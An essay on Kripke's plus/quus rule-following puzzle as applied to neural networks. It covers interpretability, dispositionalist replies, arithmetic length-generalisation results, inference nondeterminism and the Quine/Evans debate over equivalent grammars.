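# What makes a learned rule in a neural network determinate

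## What it means to ask which rule a network has learned

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) describes a puzzle, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, about what makes it true that a person follows one rule rather than another. Kripke's puzzle concerns people's use of words, but it also applies to neural networks, because a network learns from a limited number of examples and its outputs always fit more than one rule.

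Kripke's example is addition. A person has added many numbers in her life, all of them smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but suggests that by "plus" she has never meant addition. She meant *quus*, which Kripke defined like this:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

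Every sum she has worked out so far fits quus and addition equally well. If she meant quus and wants to keep using the word as she always has, she ought to answer 5. The choice of 57 is arbitrary, because everyone who has ever added has stayed below some number, and the sceptic can put the break there. The sceptic could use any function that agrees with the expected one on all the cases seen so far and differs from it elsewhere (a *quus-like* function).

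The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses of "correct". Nobody disputes that 125 is correct in the arithmetical sense. In the other sense, 125 is correct only if she means addition by "plus", and the sceptic doubts that she does. Kripke thought the sceptic's suggestion wild and surely false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the sceptic asks which one.

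The sceptic's doubt also applies to the obvious reply that she learned a general method rather than a list of sums. Suppose the method was to count out two heaps of marbles and then count them together. The sceptic can ask what she meant by "count", since she may have meant an operation that matches counting only until a heap reaches 57. Any instruction she gave herself consists of further words or thoughts, which are open to the same doubt.

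### What a network is, and what researchers look for inside it

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The input, say two numbers to add, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies that list by a table of *weights*, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The numbers that come out are the layer's *activations*, and the next layer takes them as its input. In symbols, a layer computes

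$$a = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the list coming in, $W$ the weights, $b$ the constants, $\sigma$ the non-linear step and $a$ the activations going out. A network that chooses among possible answers ends with a score for each of them, and the highest score counts as its output. Transformers, the design behind current language models, alternate layers of this sort with attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another. Each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers read.

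A training program, rather than a programmer, sets a network's weights, which usually start out random. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over a finite set of examples, and then the weights stay fixed. Unlike an ordinary computer program for addition, a trained network doesn't contain its rule as a line of code. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) draws this contrast between symbolic programs and networks, whose weights determine how they process an input without reference to rules stored elsewhere in the system.

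Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, draw a close parallel between Kripke's adder and language models, in which a model's finite training data correspond to the adder's finite history of sums. They conclude that good results on a further finite batch of examples do not establish that a model has acquired the rule. That seems right. They also show models that add almost perfectly at the number lengths they trained on and collapse on longer ones. The plus/quus problem does not predict this collapse, although they write that it does, because the sceptic still objects when Kripke's adder answers 125. A network that added correctly at every length would face the same objection. The collapse is evidence about which outputs these networks give, which is only one thing someone may want to know about them.

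*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find out how a trained network computes its outputs, by examining and altering its weights and activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural testing, which treats the network as a black box and records its outputs for a finite set of inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the working picture, in which the weights implement an algorithm. The algorithm is a series of steps that transforms the activations into an output, with different parts of the network responsible for different steps. To recover it, researchers split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis, often by changing the part and watching the output. Some researchers instead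 begin with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that behave like its intermediate results.

Single units, or neurons, often respond to several things that have nothing evident in common, so researchers look for *features* instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. Such a direction is a particular mixture of many units' values that grows when the property is present. In a network that adds numbers, one feature might be that the last digits sum to ten or more. Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" for the direction itself, and they require more than a correlation between the direction and the property. Pushing the activations along the direction must also change the behaviour that goes with the property. They caution that a direction that passes this test may still be only one of several structures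 in the network that represent the same thing.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components in the network that together carry out a given task. For example, the components that detect a carry and those that use it to raise the tens digit would form a circuit.

### Outputs, steps and content

"Which rule has the network learned?" combines three questions. For example, a network might accept any two numbers from 0 to 99 and give 125 for 68 and 57.

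One may ask which output the network gives for each input. The full list of the 10,000 possible input pairs and their outputs is the *extension* of the function the network computes. Judged by this list, the network does not compute quus, since quus gives 5 where the network gives 125.

One may also ask which steps the network takes to reach its answer. To add 68 and 57, the schoolbook method adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes down 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12. Another method starts at 68 and counts up 57 times, and a third looks the pair up in a stored table of 10,000 answers. These are different *algorithms* with the same extension, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them, though only the schoolbook method carries a 1. The difference matters in practice because damage to a part affects each method differently. Deleting the table's entry for 68 and 57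 spoils one answer, while breaking the carry from the units column spoils all 4,500 sums whose last digits add up to ten or more. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that two networks with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one of them through brittle shortcuts.

These first two questions match the upper two of the three levels at which the vision scientist David Marr proposed to describe any information-processing system. His lowest level is the physical realisation, which can also vary. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the example that either a laptop or a person with index cards can do the sorting.

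The remaining question is about *content*, or what the inputs, outputs and internal states stand for. On the natural reading, the pattern of activation that goes with "68" stands for the number 68, and the network adds 68 and 57 to get 125. If each pattern instead stands for a power of two, so that the one for 68 stands for $2^{68}$, the network takes $2^{68}$ and $2^{57}$ to their product, $2^{125}$. It now multiplies, although every internal step is the same. Similarly, the user of a slide rule adds two lengths by laying them end to end and reads a product off the scale.

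The example shows that "extension" can mean either a list of input and output patterns or a list of input and output numbers. Both readings give the same list of patterns but different lists of numbers, because the patterns stand for numbers only once they are given content. Even listing the patterns requires a prior choice about which ones count as the same state, since activations vary continuously and treating the highest score as the answer is only one way to group them. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* distinguishes grouping physical states into abstract states from interpreting those abstract states, and objects that discussions of computation usually combine the two.

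Someone who knows the full algorithm can work out the extension, but can't work out the algorithm from the extension alone. Neither the algorithm nor the extension determines the content.

### No fact, or no way of finding out

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. It conforms to the rule "pointy ears, cat; floppy ears, dog", and equally well to "slitted pupils, cat; round pupils, dog". The passage refers to Kripke, but the case as it stands is easier than his, because the two rules agree only as a result of which photographs were chosen. A doctored picture of a floppy-eared animal with slitted pupils would distinguish them, since the rules classify it differently and the network has to give some answer.

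In Kripke's puzzle, the sceptic allows the adder "complete and omniscient access" to every fact about her past behaviour, her mind and her body, as Boghossian (1989) stressed in *The Rule-Following Considerations*. If she still cannot produce a fact that favours plus over quus, ignorance is not the explanation, and the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. The puzzle therefore does not come from a shortage of cases. By contrast, a pupil who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and guesses that 10 comes next may be wrong because he has not seen the next number, which is already written on the teacher's sheet.

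Not everyone accepts that the puzzle is so free of questions about knowledge. Crispin Wright, for example, holds that a good answer must also explain how people know what they mean without inferring it. Even with this requirement, the puzzle is not about scarce evidence.

A trained network comes unusually close to the situation that the sceptic imagines. Nobody can read a living brain neuron by neuron, but a researcher with access to a network can copy its weights, record every activation, and run the same input again with a single number changed. The researcher may still not understand all these numbers, and no one can try every input to a large network. But if two descriptions of a small network still compete after these tests, missing data is a less likely explanation.

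A rule is *determinate* if the facts fix one answer about what it is, whether or not anyone can discover that answer. It is *identifiable* if only one candidate passes a stated set of tests. If a researcher tries 3,000 of the 10,000 pairs, the network's outputs on the other 7,000 are determinate, but her tests don't identify them. Trying all 10,000 makes the extension identifiable but doesn't yet show whether the network uses a carry. A rule can also be identifiable without being determinate. A test that picks the candidate with the shortest description will usually select just one, but this alone does not show that anything about the network makes that candidate its rule.

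Much of the argument about networks concerns how to get from one of these notions to the other. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduce a small network's behaviour without error, and several algorithms that pass the same causal test perfectly, so those tests do not identify the algorithm. A further argument is needed to show indeterminacy in the sense of *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026), where a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which one it is computing. Researchers often write as though such a fact must exist. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), a match between a network and a proposed algorithm does not guarantee that the network "truly implements" it. That wording presupposes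 that something beyond the match makes one algorithm the real one. This may be true, but the lack of a guarantee is not evidence for it.

### What an answer has to do

Kripke set two conditions on any fact offered in answer to the sceptic. The fact must pick out plus rather than quus, for 68 and 57 and for every other pair of numbers. It must also show why the adder is justified in answering 125, not just that she gives that answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls these the extensionality condition and the normativity condition.

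Most philosophers accept the extensionality condition, including many who disagree about whether anything could meet it. The condition is hard to meet because it applies to every case, and addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. A person's past is finite, and so, on Kripke's view, is the totality of her dispositions. Kripke considered about ten candidate facts, including dispositions, the workings of an adding machine and the simplicity of addition. He rejected them all and finally turned to the practice of a community.

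There is less agreement about the normativity condition. Some readers take it to say that meaning something by a word places a speaker under an obligation. Others take it to say that she must be able to consult whatever justifies her answer. Both readings concern agents with reasons, and it is unclear whether the condition, read either way, applies to a network. Boghossian requires only that a meaningful expression have conditions of correct use, and that whatever gives the expression its meaning settle what those conditions are. He extends this to thoughts, and holds that one can ask what would make any state with content correct, even a state without internal structure. He also thinks that "rule-following" is strictly a misnomer, since following a rule in the ordinary sense is something people do on purpose. The looser usage is harmless as long as the subject is correctness, and it lets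 one discuss the rule a network has learned without supposing that the network intends anything.

Even this modest version of the condition is not trivial to satisfy. Suppose that the network gives 124 for 68 and 57. Either it computes addition and has made a mistake, or it computes another function, whose value for 68 and 57 is 124, and has made none. The weights, activations and outputs are the same under both descriptions. The engineer who trained it will call 124 a mistake, because she wanted sums. But that standard comes from her, whereas in Kripke's story it had to come from what the adder herself meant by "plus".

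## Whether a network's dispositions fix the function it computes

The most natural answer to Kripke's sceptic is that the adder would have said "125" all along. Nobody had asked her for 68 + 57, but if someone had asked last year, that is what she would have answered. A glass is fragile in the same sense even if nobody ever drops it. Facts about what a person or thing would do in given circumstances, including circumstances that never arise, are its *dispositions*. *Dispositionalism* is the view that such facts make it true that she means addition. As an argument it runs like this:

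1. For any two numbers $m$ and $n$, there is one numeral that she is disposed to give when someone asks her for "$m$ plus $n$".
2. Taken together, these pairings of questions with answers make up a function.
3. That function is what she means by "plus".
4. The numeral she is disposed to give is always the numeral for the sum.

It follows that she means addition. In *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, Lane quotes and examines Kripke's formula for the view, which states the first three claims in one sentence. The last claim is a fact about her. The view also rules out that she means quus, as Kripke first defined it, because quus gives 5 for 68 and 57 and she is disposed to say 125.

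Lane thinks the formula assumes too much, because it refers to her giving the same numeral on different occasions, and what makes two noises the same word is itself a question about following a rule. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, a survey of the recent debate, doubts that this objection to spoken words also applies to symbols in the mind. It seems weaker still for the symbols inside a language model. The model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are chunks from a fixed, numbered list, and two occurrences of a token are the same input because they bring the same weights into the calculation. The difficulty returns only when we ask which voltages in a chip count as that token.

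### The argument from finitude

Kripke replied that the claim about "any two numbers" is false. Some numbers are so long that the adder would die before anyone had finished reading them out, so she is not disposed to give any answer. The sceptic can then redefine quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for her to have a disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all other pairs. Everything she would ever say fits both functions equally well. Giving her more dispositions, through a better memory and a longer life, would only make the functions diverge at larger numbers.

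Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never arise. A glass on Earth would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. He suggested that the adder likewise has an extended disposition to give the answer she would reach by repeating her usual procedures often enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Boghossian rejected the comparison in a 2015 paper. The glass on Alpha Centauri is the same glass with the same physical make-up, but to add extremely long numbers, the adder might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, so what she would do with it tells us little about her now.

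Boghossian seems right about this. There are many ways to enlarge a brain, and some of the enlarged brains would add the very long numbers while others would answer 5. One must already know her rule to pick out the enlargement that preserves it.

### An output for every input

A network is in a different position. Suppose that its weights stay fixed, that its arithmetic is exact, and that a fixed procedure turns its scores into an answer. The procedure takes the token with the highest score (the earlier one on the list if two tie), adds it to the text and runs the network again, until an end marker comes up or the space runs out. Each input then leads to exactly one answer. If the list has $V$ tokens and an input may contain up to $L$ of them, the number of possible inputs is

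$$V + V^2 + \dots + V^L$$

A small network for sums might have 13 tokens (ten digits, a plus sign, an equals sign and an end marker) and room for 70 of them, which allows about $10^{78}$ inputs, most of which are gibberish like "++7=". The weights fix the answer to each one, so the extension over these inputs is determinate even though nobody will ever try them all. Chat services often pick tokens at random, with better odds for higher-scoring tokens. The weights then fix only the odds, and the answer also depends on the random numbers drawn.

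So within the network's range, the sceptic finds no gap like the one the adder's dispositions leave. The sceptic can still define a quus that departs from addition beyond that range. In the example, it could depart at 23 digits, because a sum of two 23-digit numbers doesn't fit into 70 tokens together with its answer. Addition and this quus give the same answers for all the sums that do fit. Restricted to those sums, they are the same function, so someone who says only that the network adds numbers of up to 22 digits doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters to someone who says that the network has learned addition, which covers infinitely many pairs, but the network's dispositions do not support that larger claim.

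Some networks have such a limit built in because they store a separate list of numbers for each position in the text and can't handle positions beyond the last one stored. Others calculate the numbers for each position with a formula that works for any position, however large. In these networks, the weights and formula together determine an output for inputs of every length, without the invented brain that Blackburn's reply required. The function they compute is therefore determinate over an infinite domain, though in practice it usually isn't addition.

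### Right up to 20 digits, wrong at 21

Take a network that adds correctly as long as neither number has more than 20 digits, and goes wrong from 21 digits on. Its extension is as determinate as before:

$$f(x, y) = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ have at most 20 digits} \\ g(x, y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $g(x, y)$ is the network's actual output, perhaps the sum with a digit missing. As with the answer 124 for 68 and 57, one can say either that the network computes addition and makes mistakes with long numbers, or that it computes $f$, a quus-like function, without mistakes.

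Simple dispositionalism implies that the system computes $f$, because it identifies the function with the outputs the system is disposed to give. None of those outputs can then be wrong. Philosophers call this the *error problem*, and it arises for people as well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Surely Smith means addition and gets it wrong, but on the simple view he means addition without carrying, so 28 is correct.

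Barman and colleagues trained models that come close to the example, though none matches it exactly. Each model learned from 50,000 sums and fails on numbers longer than those in its training. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
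| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, added number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, added column positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Barman and colleagues read the sudden drop as a sign that the plain models never acquired the rule. They argue that someone who had the rule would continue to apply it to longer numbers, or at worst become gradually less reliable as memory and precision ran out. The drop shows that the training lengths matter a great deal, but its suddenness alone is weak evidence about whether the models acquired the rule. People say that a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds, even though it fails all at once when a sum needs nine digits.

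The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. In that row, the input marks which column each digit belongs to but gives no information about carrying or how to add a column. A Qwen model trained on this input got 34.2 per cent of sums right at 23 and 24 digits, while the plain model got none. Because the two networks were trained separately, this success doesn't show what the plain model was doing, but it suggests that part of the difficulty with long numbers lay in lining up the digits. One might call that an obstacle to adding rather than the lack of a rule for it. Barman and colleagues say that their tests do not fully separate a failure to represent long numerals from a failure to apply the procedure to them.

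### Ideal conditions, single steps and self-correction

Dispositionalists have tried to allow for mistakes by counting only some dispositions, and Lane describes how this can become circular. In Lane's example, Gertrude means addition by "plus", but she is sometimes disposed to answer one too high or to roll her eyes, and the word "fifty-seven" makes her sneeze. If all of these dispositions count, they do not yield addition. A dispositionalist can reply that she gives the sum "all else being equal", but her lapses seem to have nothing in common except that she fails to give the sum. If the dispositionalist identifies lapses that way, the account presupposes the correct answers it is meant to explain.

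Jared Warren's 2020 version is the most careful recent attempt to avoid this problem. In Reiland's summary, a disposition counts if it shows itself in the great majority of normal situations and is *stable*, meaning that repeated checking leads to the same response. A situation is normal if nothing outside or inside the person interferes with her thinking, such as fumes in the room, drunkenness or exhaustion. None of these conditions mentions addition. To handle very long numbers, Warren builds complex dispositions out of simple ones. The person is disposed to add two digits, to carry, and to move one column to the left, and these dispositions together yield an answer even for sums she would never finish.

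Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu object to this view that a person who gives the sum in every normal situation might mean addition and be right, or mean some quus-like function and be wrong. The definition of "normal" would have to exclude each of the infinitely many alternatives, and they do not see how it could without mentioning what she means. That requirement may be too strong. Warren proposes that meaning addition consists in being disposed to give the sum in normal situations, and if he is right, there is no further possibility to exclude. Guardo's objection is harder to answer. He asks why the dispositions that remain after the filtering should fix what she means, when the full set, lapses included, is just as real.

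Warren's filter also does little to show that the network that fails at 21 digits computes addition. When the network gives a wrong sum, its weights are intact and every multiplication is correct, so nothing is interfering with it and conditions are normal by Warren's standard. The wrong answer is also stable, because with exact arithmetic and a fixed procedure the same input always gives the same answer. The filter therefore selects $f$. One could count as normal only inputs of the lengths used in training, a restriction that does not mention addition either. But then the network's dispositions under normal conditions don't cover 21-digit inputs, and quus can be defined to differ from addition there.

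Other idealisations change the network, for example by training it further on longer numbers. If the new examples were sums, the network would probably learn to give sums, and if they followed some quus-like function, it would learn that instead. Whoever picks the examples has already chosen the rule, so appealing to further training is open to the charge of circularity. An engineer could demonstrate this by training the network both ways.

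Self-correction raises a slightly different version of Guardo's question. A language model that gives a wrong sum may give the right one when a user asks it to check, but it may also abandon a right answer when asked the same thing. The request is just a different input, and the model's dispositions include both the earlier and the later answer. Calling the later answer a correction already ranks it above the earlier one.

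The remaining reply appeals to single steps. It would be stronger if the network worked by steps of the right kind, and whether it does depends partly on the dispositions of its internal parts. But one can also ask a language model to write the steps out, as Barman and colleagues did.

### Kripke's challenge as a test of language models

Barman and colleagues consider a version of the dispositionalist reply suited to networks. Training gives a model a probability for every next token in every type of context, including contexts that did not appear in training, so there are facts about what it would do. They object that nothing justifies assuming that new contexts follow the same pattern as the old ones. That is a reason not to judge a model by a sample of its outputs, but it doesn't affect the dispositions themselves. One can learn what a given model does with a certain 21-digit sum by running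 it, without assuming anything about patterns.

Barman and colleagues also consider a reply from learning theory. A learner can start by guessing that every number in a sequence is positive and drop that guess if a negative number appears. It then has to revise its guess at most once, however long the sequence. They answer that this reply assumes "every" and "positive" keep their meaning as the sequence grows, which Kripke's sceptic disputes.

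They propose testing two abilities that they think rules require. One is *abstraction*, replacing particular numbers with variables to get a general formula. The other is *recursion*, applying a procedure to its own result as many times as a problem needs. They tested open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters and switched off the Qwen models' step-by-step reasoning mode.

The test of abstraction used 214 pairs of school word problems. The problems in a pair have the same structure but different stories and quantities. A model first wrote a formula for one story and then applied its own formula to the other. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they solved the second problem directly (91.6 and 90.2 per cent), but on this task they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5 per cent. It wrote 191 correct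 formulas but got the right result from only 90 of them. Long arithmetic probably explains much of the fall, since the same model managed only 45.3 per cent when it solved these problems directly from a list of the quantities. The test with large numbers is therefore an imprecise measure of whether a model grasps that a formula is general.

The recursion test bears more directly on Warren's reply. The prompt described schoolbook addition as a rule to repeat column by column, striking off the last digits each time. The model had to write down every intermediate state and then the sum. Qwen3-32B gave the correct sum for 90 of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, but it also wrote the correct states for only 24 of them. Over all lengths, it struck off the last digits correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time. It got the new carry right in 49.4 per cent of steps, about as often as it would have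 by always writing the same digit.

In one case, when adding 55,900 and 40,560, the model wrote a zero for every digit of the result, so its last state would have returned 100,000. It then gave the correct sum, 96,460.

The steps that Qwen3-32B was disposed to write don't compose into addition, although the sums it was disposed to give nearly match addition for short numbers. Anyone who gives the reply from single steps therefore has to say which of these dispositions count, and the notion of a disposition doesn't settle that. Choosing the final answers because they are correct would reintroduce addition as the standard. A defender of Warren could object that the model didn't reach its answers by the steps it wrote. The results support this objection, since only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums matched what its own last state implied. But then the relevant dispositions belong to the parts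 inside the network, and a list of what the network writes doesn't reveal them.

At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 39 per cent of sums right with the rule in the prompt, compared with 26 per cent when it simply gave the answer. The rule made most of the other models less accurate. The tests did not include the strongest models of 2026, and none of the tested models could use a calculator, so the results do not establish a limit for language models in general.

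### Machines that break down

Kripke objected to the proposal that the adder means addition because she works like a machine. On this proposal, a machine's fixed parts work in a fixed way, so its construction determines the answer to every sum, which a person's dispositions cannot do. He did so in his book, and at more length in a 1984 lecture that *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs from a transcript. The lecture was aimed at *functionalism*, the view that states of mind are like states of a program and that what matters about them is the role they play, whatever they are made of.

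Kripke began by asking which machine is meant. A device with limited memory can't multiply every pair of numbers, so multiplying can't consist in running a program that always gives the product on such a device. A Turing machine has unlimited memory, but it is an abstract program rather than hardware. Any device built to run that program will sometimes malfunction and will eventually stop working. Burgess therefore describes an operation he calls *nultiplication*, which gives the product for numbers below some $N$ and zero otherwise, where $N$ is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. No device will ever give an output that fits multiplication but not nultiplication.

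Kripke argues that physics alone cannot determine whether a device is malfunctioning, because a malfunction is a failure to do what the device is supposed to do, and physics does not specify what that is. Burgess regards this as the crux of the argument, since it answers the objection that the device would give the product if it never malfunctioned. Physics can determine only whether the device is malfunctioning *if one takes it to run program T*. An output of zero for two enormous numbers is a fault relative to a program for multiplication but correct relative to one for nultiplication. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the result as a circle, because one has to idealise a machine's behaviour and ignore its breakdowns to know which function it computes, but has to know which function it computes to know what to ignore.

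People rarely notice the circularity because the machines around them have designers who can say what the machines are for. Kripke asked his audience to imagine instead a device that fell from the sky. According to Feser's blog summary of Buechner's chapter, Buechner also argues that natural selection could not take the designer's place in the case of the brain, because for any program that selection might have favoured, there is another with the same survival value. The same problem arises in training a network, since a quus-like function that gives the expected answer on every training example produces no more error on those examples than addition does.

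In *Kripke on Functionalism and Automata* (1987), Edward Stabler answered Kripke that the usual account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function needs only a small and natural addition to avoid circularity. One could try this by stating the operating conditions in purely physical terms. A chip's data sheet gives a range of temperatures and voltages within which each transistor works as a switch. What the chip would do if it stayed within that range is a physical fact that can be stated without mentioning multiplication.

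Kripke's defender will ask why the temperature range on the data sheet should count rather than a hotter one in which half the transistors fail. It is hard to see a physical reason, but for many purposes we don't need one, because what the chip does in each range is determinate. The argument does rule out the idea that the physical device alone settles which of the two functions it *really* computes.

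### The same weights on different chips

For a neural network, the distinction between program and device is easy to draw. The weights and the formula for each layer define an abstract network, which, unlike the thousands of chips that run it in a data centre, cannot overheat. Kripke's argument applies to the claim that a particular chip is computing the abstract network's function, not to what that function is.

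A practical version of the problem drew wide attention in September 2025. A language model's *temperature* setting controls how much chance affects its choice of tokens. At temperature zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same question should always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services do not behave this way. In the lab's own test, summarised in *The Unseen Variable*, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

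The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In a common format, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost, whereas subtracting first and then adding gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the software adds numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes. The lab found that this is usually why the order changes, though many engineers had blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025) quotes the lab as saying that batch size varies with the load on the server, and that the same happens on other kinds of processor. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning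 Buy?* (2026) explains. Since the model then reads its own output, the rest of the text can differ too.

These differences can affect whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always taking the highest-scoring token. In a 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9 per cent across these combinations. In a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, the variation almost vanished.

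Has anything malfunctioned when two runs differ? The weights are the same, and every chip may have carried out every instruction correctly. The answer depends on the function against which one measures the runs, and there are at least three candidates:

- the function that the weights define in exact arithmetic, with no rounding at all;
- the function that they define with a stated number format and a stated order of addition;
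- a function that takes the whole batch as its input, including the requests of strangers.

Almost every run contains small errors if the standard is exact arithmetic, and occasionally one changes a word, but there are no errors if the standard is the function of the whole batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be fully deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. The three functions agree when the best token wins by a clear margin and can differ when the margin is small. They differ much as plus and quus do, except that their disagreements show up in ordinary use.

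The program that trained the network also rounded its calculations, and the weights are the product of that rounding, so we have reason to doubt that exact arithmetic is the ideal that the chips approximate. Different machines agree when they use the 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, but their agreement does not show that the outputs are right.

Engineers can settle the matter by specifying how the arithmetic is done. The lab wrote software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, and with it all 1,000 runs came out identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that slows the model down by 34 per cent on average, compared with the 61.5 per cent that the lab had reported. Once engineers specify the number format, the order of addition and the rule for ties, each input has one output again, and a chip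 that gives a different one has failed to run the network as specified. Kripke would point out, correctly, that the specification came from the engineers and not from the chip. But it covers only how to multiply and add the weights, not whether the network computes addition, and the same instructions would apply to a network that computed quus.

Engineers can tell a broken chip from a network that can't add by running the same specification on other chips. If a stray particle flips a bit during a sum, the other chips will disagree with the result, but when the network goes wrong at 21 digits, they will all give the same wrong answer. Kripke's machine departs from multiplication only where it breaks or runs out of memory, so someone defending the claim that it multiplies can at least say that it would do so if it kept going. That defence fails for the network, because it would still get the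 sum wrong on flawless hardware.

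## What could make one of two equivalent rules the one a network uses

A network's weights fix its answer to every input, but different algorithms can give the same answers. If a network uses one of these algorithms rather than another, some further fact about the network must make that so. Linguists and philosophers argued about the same problem in grammar long before language models existed.

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two grammars of English that allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. One follows the Latin textbooks, and the other is a leaner system due to the linguist Otto Jespersen. The boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style grammar, the boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly.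 But guiding, for Quine, is a matter of cause and effect, and each grammar *guides* only the boys who learned it and can state its rules.

Native speakers of English learned neither grammar. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that one of the two could still be the right one for them, because speakers follow rules they can't put into words. Quine asked what this means. He argued that speakers conform to both grammars only in the way a stone conforms to the law of falling bodies. If one grammar is right in some further sense, that must be connected to how speakers are disposed to behave. Their dispositions to accept or reject sentences can't show which grammar is right, because both grammars allow the same sentences.

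Two equivalent grammars might divide a sentence ABC differently, one into AB and C and the other into A and BC. Quine argued that asking native speakers which division is the real one would teach us little, because we don't yet understand the question ourselves. Asking a language model how it adds is no better, since Qwen3-32B often wrote steps that did not lead to the sum it gave. Quine suggested that speakers' dispositions to make certain transformations or inferences might still decide between the grammars, and he asked Chomsky's side for a criterion.

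### A language with a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans offered a criterion in 1981, using a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are a hundred sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Ga" that John is happy, and "Fb" that Harry is bald. One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has twenty axioms, one for each word, and a rule of combination that makes a sentence true if the person named has the property the predicate stands for. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning.

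Evans proposed that a speaker who tacitly knows a theory has a separate disposition for each expression to which the theory gives its own axiom. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that these are dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and that the speaker need not believe the axioms themselves. The two theories then make different predictions about which abilities a speaker gains or loses together. If a speaker who understands all ten predicates learns what one sentence with a new name means, she can also understand nine sentences she has never heard if she has a disposition for each word, but only the one she learned if she has a disposition for each sentence. Similarly, an injury that destroyed her understanding of "F" would take away ten sentences at once if she works word by word, whereas a speaker with a hundred separate dispositions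 could lose any one sentence and keep the other ninety-nine.

Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief. A rat that avoids a poisonous food uses its information only to avoid that food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can also keep it from her family, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. Tacit knowledge of an axiom is like the rat's state in this respect, because it serves only to produce and understand sentences. The blog essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) concludes that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge at all, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts. That may be right, but we can accept Evans's criterion for which algorithm a network uses without calling anything knowledge.

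Martin Davies refined the criterion in 1987 by adding patterns of revision to patterns of loss. A third theory of the same language has no separate rule of combination and instead builds combination into its axioms for predicates. Its axiom for "F" states that "F" with any name is true if the person named is bald. A speaker who lost this axiom would lose the same ten sentences as before, so patterns of loss don't distinguish this theory from the one with twenty axioms and a rule. But if a speaker with a separate rule came to think that putting a predicate before a name denies the property, her understanding of all hundred sentences would change together, whereas a speaker without a separate rule would have to revise ten axioms.

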